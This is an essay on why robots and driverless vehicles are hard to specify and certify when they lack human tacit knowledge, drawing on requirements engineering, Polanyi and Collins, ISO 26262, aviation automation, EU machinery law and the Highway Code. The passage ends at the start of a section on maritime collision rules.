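# Specifying and certifying robots that lack human tacit knowledge

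## Requirements, certification and tacit knowledge

Before a machine may do a dangerous job, someone checks it against a behaviour specification, safety standards and operating rules. The person who works with it often needs a licence too. Most of these documents were developed when a competent person operated the machine or stood close by, and they leave out much that such a person would supply. Robots, including driverless cars and uncrewed ships and aircraft, now do some of this work without that person. The people who build and approve them have to find out what the documents omit and compensate for it. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which a person has and acts on but has not stated, and often cannot state. Common sense is the part of tacit knowledge that people assume nearly every adult has about objects, other people and social rules.

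### Requirements, specifications and domain assumptions

Software engineers have an exact test for whether a description leaves something out. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published it in 1997 in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". Requirements engineering is the work of establishing what a system is for before anyone builds it. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for students, condenses the paper's definitions. A requirement, R, states what the customer wants to be true in the world once the system is in use. A specification, S, describes how the machine must behave, precisely enough for someone to build and check it. Domain knowledge, K, consists of facts about the world that are true regardless of what the machine does. Engineers also call such a fact a domain assumption when R depends on it, because it may turn out to be false.

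As Zave explains, the framework settles what it means to finish the job of requirements engineering. The job is done when

K, S ⊢ R

where the sign in the middle stands for "entail". If every statement in K is true, and the machine does everything in S, then R has to be true as well.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, which uses the letter E for K, gives the example of a lift. The customer wants the car to come to the floor where someone has pressed the button. The controlling computer cannot observe the car directly. It is connected only to the motor switch and to a sensor at each floor, so everything else has to come from facts about the equipment. The sensor is on while the car is anywhere between 8.25 inches below the floor and a quarter of an inch above it. A rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. The specification can then be just to run the motor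 upwards until the sensor at the right floor comes on, then switch it off. The car trips the sensor 8.25 inches below the floor, coasts for 8, and stops a quarter of an inch short of level. The program works because the car coasts 8 inches, a fact that appears nowhere in its instructions. If a worn brake let the car coast for 12 inches, the computer would still meet its specification, but passengers would trip over a step of nearly four inches.

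Jackson requires R to follow from K and S "with no further knowledge of the environment". Anything a reader must add from experience to complete the argument is a gap in K or S, even if every reader would add the same thing.

A false statement in K does as much damage as a missing one. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives the example of an automatic handbrake that should release when the driver wants to start. Its designers have the controller release the brake when the engine speeds up, assuming that this happens because the driver has pressed the accelerator. On a hot day, the air conditioner also speeds up the engine. The brake then releases when the driver doesn't want to move, even though the controller has followed its specification exactly. Van Lamsweerde uses a separate term, "expectations", for assumptions about how people will behave. The machine cannot enforce these,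 so someone may have to write a procedure for people to follow.

### The medicine for ward 4

Suppose a hospital pharmacist gives a porter a bag and tells him to take it to ward 4. He does, and nobody thinks about it again. Later the hospital buys a robot for the job, a wheeled cabinet with a locked drawer. The robot's engineers might write the following.

- **R:** Within thirty minutes a nurse on ward 4 has the medicine, and the delivery has harmed nobody.
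- **S:** Drive to the point marked "ward 4" on the map, stopping for anything in the way. Sound a chime. Unlock the drawer when someone presses the button. Drive back.
- **K:** The marked point is ward 4. The corridors and lifts are passable. A nurse is free to answer the chime. Whoever presses the button is a nurse. A cabinet that stops for obstacles harms nobody.

On paper this is a decent argument, and R does follow. Then a six-year-old visitor hears the chime and presses the button. Or the robot arrives while staff are resuscitating a patient in the first bay, parks in the doorway they need, and chimes. The porter would have managed both without instructions, along with a good deal else:

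| What the porter does unasked | Where it belongs | The sentence nobody wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Does not hand the medicine to a child | S | Unlock the drawer only for ward staff. |
| Waits if staff are resuscitating a patient | S | During a resuscitation, keep clear and keep quiet. |
| Goes to the second floor, where ward 4 has moved while painters are in | K | Ward 4 is on the second floor until March. |
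| Does not leave the bag on an empty desk | K | Patients and visitors pick up what they find within reach. |
| Lets a patient on a trolley take the lift first | S | Give way to patients at lifts. |
| Takes the bag back if something inside has broken | S | Return damaged medicine to the pharmacy. |

Adding these sentences helps, but it takes more work than it seems. Jackson allows a specification to include only conditions that the machine can evaluate from what it senses and events that it controls. A drawer cannot sense whether someone is a nurse. The hospital could issue badges and fit a reader, and S would then mention badges, but K would need a new assumption that whoever holds a badge works on the ward. Jackson gives a similar example of a customer who wants a lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot tell one passenger from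 another, so no program can meet this requirement without different equipment.

The words a robot uses to report events need the same care as its sensors. Jackson recounts that in 1979 a control panel at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. A robot that records "delivered" whenever its drawer has opened and closed would have the same fault.

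When the hospital relied on a human porter, its K included the unwritten expectation that he was a competent adult who would behave sensibly. This expectation covered the whole table and many rows that nobody has thought of. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, find the same habit in aviation, driving and other trades. Designers assume that any trained pilot, driver or operator will behave "professionally", and no system requirement spells out what that means. The things an operator would obviously never do tend to go unrecorded for the same reason. When the porter leaves, the expectation no longer holds, and the engineers must state explicitly everything it covered.

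It is disputed whether they could ever finish writing them. Jackson himself warns that any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions, and some engineers describe a semantic gap between what people intend a system to do and what is written in its specification. But an earlier difficulty is that the porter may be unable to help them.

### Knowing more than we can tell

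Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the term "tacit knowledge". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from skills such as cycling and swimming. A cyclist knows how to keep her balance even if she has no idea how she does it, or is quite wrong about it. The best-known wording of the claim, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from his book *The Tacit Dimension*.

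Polanyi's explanation is that a person doing something skilful attends to the whole performance and relies on its parts without attending to them. He calls this knowing the parts tacitly. Switching attention to the parts spoils the performance, as when a batsman watches his bat instead of the ball. People recognise others in a similar way. The British police of Polanyi's day had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was still only one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of his accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

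Polanyi argues that teaching a skill does not show that the teacher can put it into words. A teacher who relies on the pupil's intelligent effort to carry out the instructions has not defined what the pupil has to do. The pupil works out the rest himself, and in doing so discovers something that the teacher could not tell him. Similarly, a porter can follow the instruction "Take this to ward 4" because he works out what it leaves out.

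Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, describes what can happen when a company overlooks such knowledge. Some years ago she visited a chemical plant that had just gathered its instrument readings into a central control room. The room gave the company less control than it had expected. Experienced operators had been anticipating trouble from new smells and changes in sound as they walked through the plant, and they couldn't notice these from the control room. This is one visit, recalled long afterwards, but it fits the scheme closely. Apparently nobody had listed the operators' walks as a source of information until the walks stopped, although the old process relied on them.

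Requirements engineers call tacit knowledge "unknown knowns". According to *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026), they uncover it mainly through interviews, which is difficult because people either do not realise they have the knowledge or struggle to articulate it. The first problem is easier to solve, since a good question can quickly make someone aware of what they know.

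### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Polanyi's claim is about what the skilled person can say. He accepted that motion studies might identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, though he thought such studies were always incomplete. So the porter's silence does not show that nobody could write the knowledge down. The sociologist Harry Collins asked why a given piece of knowledge is tacit, and his *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* distinguishes three kinds.

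*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that went unsaid because someone was keeping a secret or did not realise what the other person needed to hear. Collins found a lot of it among scientists learning to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. It can be made explicit fairly easily, at least a bit at a time. Knowledge of ward 4's temporary move is an example.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge lies in bodily skill. The standard example in Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* is balancing on a bicycle. Collins holds that science could in principle describe this knowledge too, even if the description would be little use to a learner. The porter's skill at slipping through a crowded corridor with a bag of glass vials is also somatic. A robot has a different body, so its designers need a method that suits wheels and motors and don't need to copy the porter's.

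*Collective* tacit knowledge comes from living in a society. In Collins's example of the master baker, machines can take over much of the baking, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal depends on what people in that society accept. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, contrast a salute with a greeting. A salute is the same movement each time, but a greeting has to change with the occasion, and repeating the same one in the wrong company may come across as a joke or an insult. This knowledge lets the hospital porter see that the family by the lift has just had bad news and take the stairs instead.

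Collins says that people cannot make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", and he allows that some future genius might explain social life scientifically. He sees no barrier in principle to making relational and somatic knowledge explicit. The three kinds are hard to sort in practice because they usually occur together in any one activity. Both of the porter's best-known omissions look relational once somebody has mentioned them, because anyone can write a rule about children or about resuscitation. It is much harder to write down how the porter would recognise a situation that calls for the same tact but that nobody has mentioned yet.

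Knowledge that people cannot write down can still be passed on, as when children acquire collective knowledge without a manual. Collins based his earlier criticism of artificial intelligence on programs with hand-written rules. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) turned to neural networks, which learn from examples. He granted that they come much closer to human socialisation, but insisted that learning from the internet is not the same thing. In 2026, he and Thorne argued that language models fall short because they lack access, at least for now, to the spoken exchanges of closed groups of experts. They added that unforeseen developments could overturn their arguments. His classification therefore helps explain much of what a specification can contain, but does not settle what a machine might learn.

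### What a certifier checks

Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a system meets stated rules or standards. Winfield and Studley (2023), in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, give the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition, "the provision by an independent body of written assurance" that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but regulators rely on them as something to measure against. For a machine, the certifier examines things such as its design, the hazards its makers have identified, and test results. The outcome depends a good deal on the setting. Winfield and Studley point out that a personal care robot in a British hospital arguably comes under the workplace safety regulator, whereas in 2023 no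 regulator covered the same robot in a private home.

Fisher and colleagues describe certification as a legal assessment more than a scientific one. A certifier checks a machine against written documents. If none of them mentions children at the drawer, the ward 4 robot can pass every test and still give a child the medicine. The published standards do not fill this gap. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, reports that ISO's standards for industrial and personal care robots cover physical matters such as collision forces and emergency stops, but finds nothing in them on how a system should handle an ambiguous instruction or recognise when it should decline to act.

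Authorities also certify people, a practice that Fisher and colleagues trace to the craft guilds of the twelfth century. A driving examiner sees the candidate handle a small sample of the situations that can arise on the road. She never asks whether he would stop for a child chasing a ball, because she can assume that a person who has grown up among other people would.

A certifier cannot assume that a robot has the tacit knowledge a human worker would have. Any job a robot takes over therefore raises two questions. Where does the existing process rely on unstated human knowledge? Can engineers supply that knowledge, or a substitute for it, in another way? They might write more of it down and keep the robot within an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is designed to work. They might have the robot learn it, or keep a person available to answer the robot's questions.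 Or the certifier might stop asking for a complete specification and instead judge a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the robot is safe enough for its owners' intended use.

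## How engineering safety standards rely on a human operator

Engineers write the operator into many safety standards, usually as someone who will step in when the machine fails. In *Summarising a Framework for the Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2021) reviewed standards for aircraft, railways, robots and software and found only one, a British guide to ethical robot design, that considered fully autonomous machines. Other standards that touched on autonomy seemed to assume either that a driver, pilot or operator could quickly resolve any conflict, or that the machine would never have to make its own decision in an unanticipated situation. Committees have since revised several standards, but much of the reliance on an operator remains, and the car industry even expresses it as a number.

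### Cars and the controllability rating

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety, meaning safety from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic equipment. As Schildbach (2018) explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, engineers list the ways a function could go wrong and the driving situations in which each malfunction might hurt someone. They rate each combination on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure is how often the car is in that situation, from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently). Controllability is how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm once the hazard arises, from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Engineers base this last rating on an average driver who is fit to drive and has ordinary training.

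If none of the three ratings is zero, the engineers add them up. A total of 10 gives "automotive safety integrity level" D, the strictest, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total, or a zero in any rating, requires only the company's normal quality management.

Suppose a lane-keeping assistant can develop a fault that makes it tug the steering wheel weakly towards the next lane. At motorway speed the resulting crash could kill someone, so the severity is S3. People drive on motorways all the time, so the exposure is E4. Almost any driver would hold the wheel against the tug without thinking, so the controllability is C1. The total is 8, and the assistant needs level B. In a car with no driver, nobody is holding the wheel, so the controllability is C3. The total rises to 10, and the same equipment needs level D instead of level B.

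| Can a driver prevent the harm? | Total with S3 and E4 | Level | Permitted rate of dangerous random hardware failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0, in general | not added | none | no special target |
| C1, easily | 8 | B | 100 per billion hours |
| C2, usually | 9 | C | 100 per billion hours |
| C3, hardly or not at all | 10 | D | 10 per billion hours |

If a driver can easily catch the wheel, the manufacturer can therefore use hardware that fails ten times as often. The difference is a hundredfold when a manufacturer wants to skip the full procedure because a component has a good record on the road. Schildbach gives the highest acceptable incident rate in that case as 100 per billion hours at level B and one per billion hours at level D.

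In Jackson's terms, the C1 rating adds to K the statement that the driver will correct a gentle tug. This is better than leaving the expectation unwritten, as the hospital did with its porter. But the rating records only how well drivers cope. An engineer who has to replace the driver can tell from it how much is missing, but would still have to find out what drivers notice and do.

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives some typical ratings. Unwanted braking and some steering failures are rated D, while the loss of the brake lights or a rear-view camera is rated B. The paper predicts that automation will raise the ratings of some systems because drivers will be less available to help. For example, a driver whose rear-view screen goes blank can look over her shoulder, but a driverless car may have no other way to see behind it.

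Raising the level makes malfunctions rarer, but the car still has to respond when one occurs. Schildbach points out a "tacit assumption" in ISO 26262 that a car is safe once it has detected a fault and switched off the faulty function. This is reasonable for a lane-keeping assistant, because the driver keeps steering. A driverless car that switches off its steering on a motorway could crash, because no driver is there to take over. Schildbach expected the standard's second edition, due later in 2018, to help by treating the continued availability of a function as a safety property in its own right.

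Schildbach keeps the controllability scale and lets the rating rise to C3. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the scale cannot apply directly to a driverless car because it measures a driver's chance of avoiding harm. They would measure "transferability" and "predictability" instead. Transferability is the car's ability to switch from a failed driving system to a backup and reach a safe condition before the fault does harm. Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate the car's next move before they have to commit to their own.

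Transferability has four classes, from T0 (a seamless switch) to T3 (no workable backup). A company might claim T1 because its lorry can pull over onto the hard shoulder. Where parked vehicles block the shoulder, the lorry can only stop in its lane, which might be T2. The company would then have to qualify its claim, test further, or keep the lorry off such roads. The classes give a certifier a specific claim to test, for instance by deliberately causing faults. Half of the paper's authors work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, and they offer the scheme to standards bodies as a supplement to ISO 26262. The scheme would still rely on human judgement, because predictability involves people outside the car. A pedestrian who can tell from how a car slows that it will let her cross is also using tacit knowledge.

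### Hazards without a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers only departures from what the designers intended. Van Lamsweerde's automatic handbrake released at the wrong moment while working exactly as designed. A second standard, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases. It deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", which means hazards from a function that works as designed but isn't good enough. The function might misread a scene or choose badly between two manoeuvres.

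Schildbach considered such hazards trivial or minor for traditional systems such as airbags and stability control, but a major challenge for automated cars. This is probably because the driver of an ordinary car does most of the perceiving and deciding, and nobody had to specify how she does it. ISO 21448 makes engineers responsible for this part of the driver's job. It requires them to look for situations in which the design is inadequate, but it can't list what the driver knew. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), ISO 21448 mostly refers back to the older ISO 26262 for evaluating risks, so engineers who apply ISO 21448 to a driverless car presumably meet the controllability problem again.

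### Aircraft that hand over to the pilots

Aircraft designers also treat switching off as a safe response. When an autopilot's sensors fail or contradict one another too much, it disconnects and the pilots fly the aircraft themselves. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) examines what would happen to safety approval if software took over the work of one of an airliner's two pilots. Researchers from Honeywell and the research institute SRI International wrote it for a NASA project called ARIAS. They found that current practice implicitly assumes that disconnecting the automation and giving control back to the pilot is safe. The usual hazard analyses mostly do not examine this assumption.

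The assumption of a human operator also affects how engineers calculate the chance of a critical failure. They may calculate it over a short period, such as the few minutes of a landing. If the automation has to keep working throughout the flight, they must calculate it over the whole flight. For a ten-hour flight with a five-minute landing, that period is 120 times as long.

Alves and colleagues also describe what pilots contribute when nothing has failed. Traditional automation consists of separate systems with narrow jobs, such as holding a course or managing fuel. Pilots use these systems together to complete a flight. They know which procedure suits the situation, watch the weather and talk to air traffic control. They learn to do this through training and experience, and much of this ability, according to the report, is tacit knowledge "organized and deployed using general intelligence".

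The second pilot is valuable largely for giving a second opinion, which the report suggests may be the main reason for having two pilots. In many crashes, the pilot at the controls has misread the situation and persisted while colleagues tried to point out the error. The report's example is Air India flight 855 in 1978. Software replacing the second pilot would have to detect the mistake and then persuade a frightened and stubborn person, which is much harder than displaying a warning. Both pilots also keep up with changes in flight rules and operating procedures. The software would need its own way of receiving these changes, and it could follow a different edition of the manual from the remaining pilot.

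The report considers three ways to give software comparable abilities. Engineers could write detailed requirements for every phase of flight, train the software on the behaviour of human pilots, or have it plan its actions from a model of a complete flight. According to the report, the first two, and machine learning especially, would probably be brittle in unforeseen circumstances. It notes that a system trained on emergency procedures learns only the ones it has seen. This judgement concerns the methods of 2018, and newer systems need their own tests.

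### The "never give up" problem

The automation in a single-pilot aircraft can't always hand control to the pilot, who may be busy fighting a fire in the cockpit. Alves and colleagues conclude that the automation must "never give up", and may have to keep flying in conditions for which it has not been and could not be certified.

In 2009 ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured airspeed on Air France flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was cruising at high altitude, where there is little margin between flying too slowly and too fast. The recommended procedure is to hold pitch and thrust constant, but the crew lost control and the aircraft crashed into the Atlantic. In 1989 United flight 232 lost all its hydraulics, which its normal steering depended on. Its pilots steered by varying the thrust of the engines on either side, and most of the people on board survived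 the crash landing at Sioux City.

The United crew improvised a way to fly, which is the kind of rescue the handover is supposed to make possible, but the Air France crew had a written procedure and did not carry it out. The report suggests that software could have offered to hold pitch and thrust in the Air France case, and might have done slightly better than the procedure by combining the last good airspeed readings with the current ground speed. For the United case, it suggests software that adapts its control of the aircraft to whatever still works. No one could certify the result as safe in either case. Two accidents are too few to show how often pilots save an aircraft that the automation has stopped flying, or how often they lose one that software could have kept flying.

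A certifier who insists on proof of safety would have to forbid the software to attempt a landing, which would leave the aircraft worse off. Pilots can get a licence without proving that they can land an airliner with no hydraulics. Alves and colleagues therefore propose relaxed certification requirements for these emergencies. Air traffic control would treat the aircraft as if a pilot had declared an emergency, and the software would abandon the planned route and try to land as soon as possible. They worry that manufacturers might use the exemption to avoid proper certification for hard cases that need it, and that the software might enter its emergency mode when there is no emergency. They hope that an independent "safe flight" monitor would prevent the second problem.

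### Machinery and the person who reads the instructions

Factory machines and power tools depend on people in a less dramatic way. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) lists the general design standard, ISO 12100, among those that put European machinery law into practice. That law is the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). Both the standard and the regulation require the manufacturer to start by stating the machine's limits, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer then identifies the hazards within those limits and reduces the risks in a fixed order. In the consolidated text (European Union, 2026), the first step is to design the hazard out. If this is impossible, the manufacturer adds protection such as guards. Last, it tells users about the remaining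 risks and any training or protective equipment they need.

A circular saw needs a sharp blade, so its maker can't design out the main hazard. A guard covers most of the blade, and the instructions address the remaining risk by telling the user to wear goggles, clamp the wood and keep children away. The instructions work only if someone reads them, understands them and fills in what they leave out, such as how far away a child has to be. This reliance on the reader is nearly explicit in the Regulation, which requires instructions for non-professional users to suit the "general education and acumen" that one can reasonably expect of them. The Regulation doesn't define this acumen, and a definition has hardly been necessary for human readers.

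The definitions also depend on people. "Intended use" means use in accordance with the instructions. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" means use that departs from the instructions but may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". A manufacturer's staff can predict that somebody will stand on a washing machine to change a light bulb because they are people and have probably done the same themselves.

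If a household robot uses the saw, it isn't the operator, because the Regulation defines an operator as a person. Its mistakes with the saw aren't human behaviour either. The robot may well be able to read the manual, but the saw's maker wrote it for someone who already knew why sawdust in the eye is bad and what a toddler is likely to do next. A robot that uses other machines therefore raises doubts about their risk assessments as well as its own.

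From 2023 to 2025, Memmesheimer and colleagues evaluated robots in a public library, a park and a pedestrian underpass. The industrial safety tests they started from were designed for healthy working adults who have been introduced to the risks of their workplace. In a park, there are children and elderly people who don't know what the robot might do and may be unable to get out of its way. Industrial tests of whether a machine can detect a person use simple shapes. For driverless industrial trucks, these are two dark cylinders that represent someone standing and someone lying down. Passing such a test shows that the robot can detect a body, but not that it would treat someone asleep on the grass differently from someone who has collapsed.

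The same study describes hazards other than collisions with people. A robot that collects litter might pick up someone's medical supplies, or knock over a charcoal grill and scatter the embers. A human cleaner would avoid both without being told to. Only a few of the standards the researchers reviewed explicitly address such challenges.

### Robots without a defined task

This method is even harder to apply to a general-purpose robot, because the buyer is meant to decide what it will do. Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine that learns or otherwise changes its own behaviour and works with some autonomy must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The maker of a household humanoid could comply by listing a few permitted chores, but the robot would then lose most of its generality. If the maker instead defined the task as "housework", the definition would exclude almost nothing,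 and the risk assessment would have to cover knives, kettles, ladders, bleach and the family's medicines.

In *Rethinking robotic safety*, Sharif (2026) argues that safety practice under ISO 12100 still assumes predictable, pre-programmed movements, which let engineers work out and document the worst case. He proposes safety zones that software adjusts continuously as the robot and the people around it move. Sharif has a commercial interest as a founder of 3Laws, a robot safety company, but he describes the problem fairly. Moving zones could prevent many collisions whatever the task, but they wouldn't prevent harm that involves no collision, such as a robot handing a child the wrong bottle.

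The latest standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218:2025, makes safety depend even more explicitly on the task. Manufacturers had been selling "collaborative" robot arms to work beside people without a cage. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that this encouraged a belief that the arms were safe in themselves. The revised second part of the standard lets a company validate only an application as collaborative, not the robot alone. This makes sense because an arm that is harmless with a sponge is dangerous with a knife. But somebody then has to examine each application, and a general-purpose robot may take on a new one every few minutes.

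The revision also incorporates the contact limits from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, which restrict how hard a robot may press or strike each part of the body. The limits rest partly on a University of Mainz experiment that measured the pressure at which pain begins at 29 places on the body. Because the subjects were 100 healthy adults, a company can't simply apply the limits in a nursery or a care home.

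Humanoids are also hard to switch off safely. A robot that balances on two legs has to keep adjusting its posture, so it falls over if someone cuts the power. The Machinery Regulation generally requires an emergency stop that halts a dangerous process quickly "without creating additional risks", but a heavy robot could hit a bystander as it falls. Switching off is also no longer a safe response to a fault in cars and aircraft when there is no driver or pilot, but in a humanoid the reason is that the robot needs power to stay upright.

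According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 25785-1, no existing standard fully covered balancing robots in industry. The standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, does not apply in industrial settings. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported in February that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the new standard and aimed to publish it around May 2028. By June 2026 ISO had reached a committee draft. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it does not cover humanoids in homes. It covers robots "used as intended" or misused in ways the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. The drafters have therefore kept the two conditions that make the older method workable, a defined use and people whom an employer can train.

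The main standard for robots used among the general public is ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and the new edition covers service robots in both personal and commercial use. In June 2026 ISO listed the new edition as a final draft awaiting approval. It may have been published since, because *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a webinar page from the testing company Intertek, already calls it "EN ISO 13482:2026". ISO is also drafting a set of common safety requirements for industrial and service robots. The April 2026 entry from ISO (2026) says that service robots may be used with people of "any age or ability".

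The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a law that came into force in July 2026 takes machinery out of the main technical rules of the EU's AI Act and requires the European Commission to put equivalent rules for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission writes those rules, a company that wants to sell a humanoid in Europe won't know exactly what requirements its AI must meet.

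### Operators as a "necessary general intelligence"

All these standards give the operator a limited part, such as catching the wheel, taking over from the autopilot or reading the manual. *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System* (Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, 2009) argues that the real part is much larger. Following a procedure in the real world takes interpretation and judgement, and the paper describes the operator's role as that of a "necessary general intelligence". Many people, including some safety engineers, think operators just follow procedures, so that safety depends on writing the right ones. The paper calls this view "quite wrong", though it is convenient because it lets an analyst treat a person as a slightly unreliable machine. Some researchers go further than the paper and hold that complex systems stay safe only because people improvise in ways that no procedure could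 contain.

Their example from air traffic control resembles Shaw's chemical plant. Controllers used paper strips, one for each flight, to track aircraft. An experiment without the strips found few problems in the short term. A later study of how controllers actually worked found various uses for the strips over longer periods that the experiment had missed. An engineer who relied on the experiment alone could have removed the strips in good conscience, and might do the same with an operator.

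In 2009 Alexander and colleagues could say that general intelligence was far beyond any machine, but that claim now needs evidence from current systems. Their claim about procedures does not depend on what machines can do. If operators were interpreting the documents all along, a robot that follows the same documents to the letter will behave differently from the operators, however capable it is.

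Alexander and colleagues warn against answering every robot hazard with "the operator will prevent that". An operator whose job is to prevent accidents is a safety function, and engineers need evidence that the function will work, as they would for a brake. Evidence from nuclear and chemical plants shows that operators struggle to stay vigilant through long quiet periods, and then have to intervene suddenly without the understanding or practice they need. Alexander and colleagues call this the "control-room problem". They thought pilots and air traffic controllers largely avoided it because their work kept them busy, but that supervisors of uncrewed aircraft would not.

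Nine years later, Alves and colleagues expected airline pilots to face the same problem as automation had them supervising more and flying less. Pilots who mostly watch tend to rely on the automation too much and may lose track of what it is doing. As the automation improves, they also get less practice for when it fails. So the C1 rating for the gentle tug on the wheel may be right for a driver who is steering, but much too generous for one whose hands have been off the wheel for three hours.

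The Machinery Regulation directs designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which would rule out many jobs that consist of watching a robot in case it needs help. A person who only answers a robot's questions remotely has a different job, but still has to understand a situation quickly from the outside. Alexander and colleagues hoped for new forms of control that would keep people continuously involved, so that they stayed awake and in practice, but had no design for one.

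## How rules of the road and the sea rely on human readers

Safety standards for machines treat the operator as one safeguard among several, whereas traffic rules are instructions to the operator. Their drafters could count on a reader who knew what a collision was, could guess what other drivers were about to do, and wanted to get home safely. Driverless cars and uncrewed ships have to follow the same rules, so their engineers must turn instructions for people into a specification.

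### Overtaking under Highway Code Rule 163

Under Rule 163 of the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, a driver who has passed another vehicle should return to the left "as soon as you can but do not cut in" (*Using the road (159 to 203)*). Most drivers do this easily, but for a driverless car, engineers need a condition that a computer can check.

Let g be the gap between the back of the car and the front of the vehicle it has passed. "Do not cut in" implies a minimum gap, g_min. "As soon as you can" implies a maximum delay, d. The condition is then:

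- The car starts to move back only if g ≥ g_min.
- It starts no more than d seconds after g first reaches g_min, provided that the lane is free.

A computer could check this easily, but the Code gives no value for g_min or d.

The nearest figure is in Rule 168, under which a driver should drop back to two seconds behind a car that overtakes her and pulls into the gap in front. Suppose the engineers use this figure for a car overtaking a 50 mph lorry at 60 mph. Two seconds at 50 mph is about 45 metres. The car gains only 4.5 metres a second on the lorry, so it has to stay out for ten seconds after clearing it. On a two-way road, it would travel about 270 metres on the wrong side in that time, and an oncoming car at the same speed would cover the same distance. The cautious gap would therefore make a head-on crash more likely. Rule 168 also implies that overtakers often leave less than two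 seconds, since otherwise the other driver would not need to drop back.

With a half-second gap, the car could return after two and a half seconds, about 11 metres ahead of the lorry. Whether this counts as cutting in depends on what the car does next. If it keeps pulling away, the lorry driver needn't do anything, but if it brakes for a bend, the lorry may hit it. The right gap also depends on the road surface and the lorry's brakes, and on any oncoming traffic, because most drivers would accept a tighter gap to avoid a head-on crash. "As soon as you can" is also unclear when there is a second lorry 200 metres ahead, because some drivers would move back between the two lorries and others would stay out until they had passed both.

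The engineers could instead define cutting in by its effect. Under Rule 167, drivers should not overtake where they would force someone else to swerve or slow down, so a car might count as cutting in if the driver behind has to brake. This is closer to the purpose of the rule, but the car would have to predict how a stranger will react, and some nervous drivers brake whenever anyone pulls in front of them. The engineers would no longer need the missing number in S, but they would have to add a doubtful assumption about other drivers to K.

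The Code gives some figures, as a guide, for passing vulnerable road users. Drivers should leave a cyclist at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 mph, and "more space" at higher speeds. They should pass a horse at under 10 mph, leaving at least two metres, and leave more room in bad weather or at night. An engineer can program the 1.5 metres but has to guess the right distance at 40 mph.

### How examiners judge a gap

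A driving instructor can teach without a value for g_min. She can sit beside a learner and say "not yet" until he can tell for himself when the gap is big enough. Polanyi described this kind of teaching.

Examiners don't have a value either. *Overtaking, meeting and crossing other traffic*, a page for learners, lists "sufficient clearance" among the things examiners look for, which replaces one vague phrase with another. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) runs driving tests in Great Britain. Under its official *Guide to assessment and marking*, an examiner compares the candidate's driving with an expected outcome and grades any fault by how far it departs from that outcome and by the circumstances. Suppose a candidate looks properly at a junction but misjudges the distance of an approaching car and makes it slow down. If this puts nobody at risk, it is a "driving fault", and a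 candidate can pass with up to 15 of those. Pulling out without looking properly is a serious fault, and one serious fault is enough to fail.

DVSA acknowledges that its guide "cannot include all of the situations". To keep marking uniform, it relies on experienced trainers, supervision and a few rules of thumb. For example, an examiner should imagine that the rest of the drive was perfect and ask whether this one fault would justify failing the candidate. An engineer cannot simply look up what examiners mean by "cut in", because examiners learn to make that judgement much as drivers do, by practising with someone who can already make it.

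Acceptable driving also depends on the conditions and the driver. DVSA's *Explaining more about the top 10 driving test faults* (2024) reminds learners that a legal speed can still be too fast for the weather or the traffic. People retaking the test after a disqualification are usually experienced, and the marking guide instructs examiners not to penalise them for being better than learners at using gaps in traffic. A driverless car with very fast reactions might pull into even smaller gaps, but the person behind it would have ordinary human reactions.

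### The ordinary practice of seamen

Ships follow the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), whose present form dates from 1972. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS* (2019), Porathe considered them from the point of view of a programmer writing collision-avoidance software.

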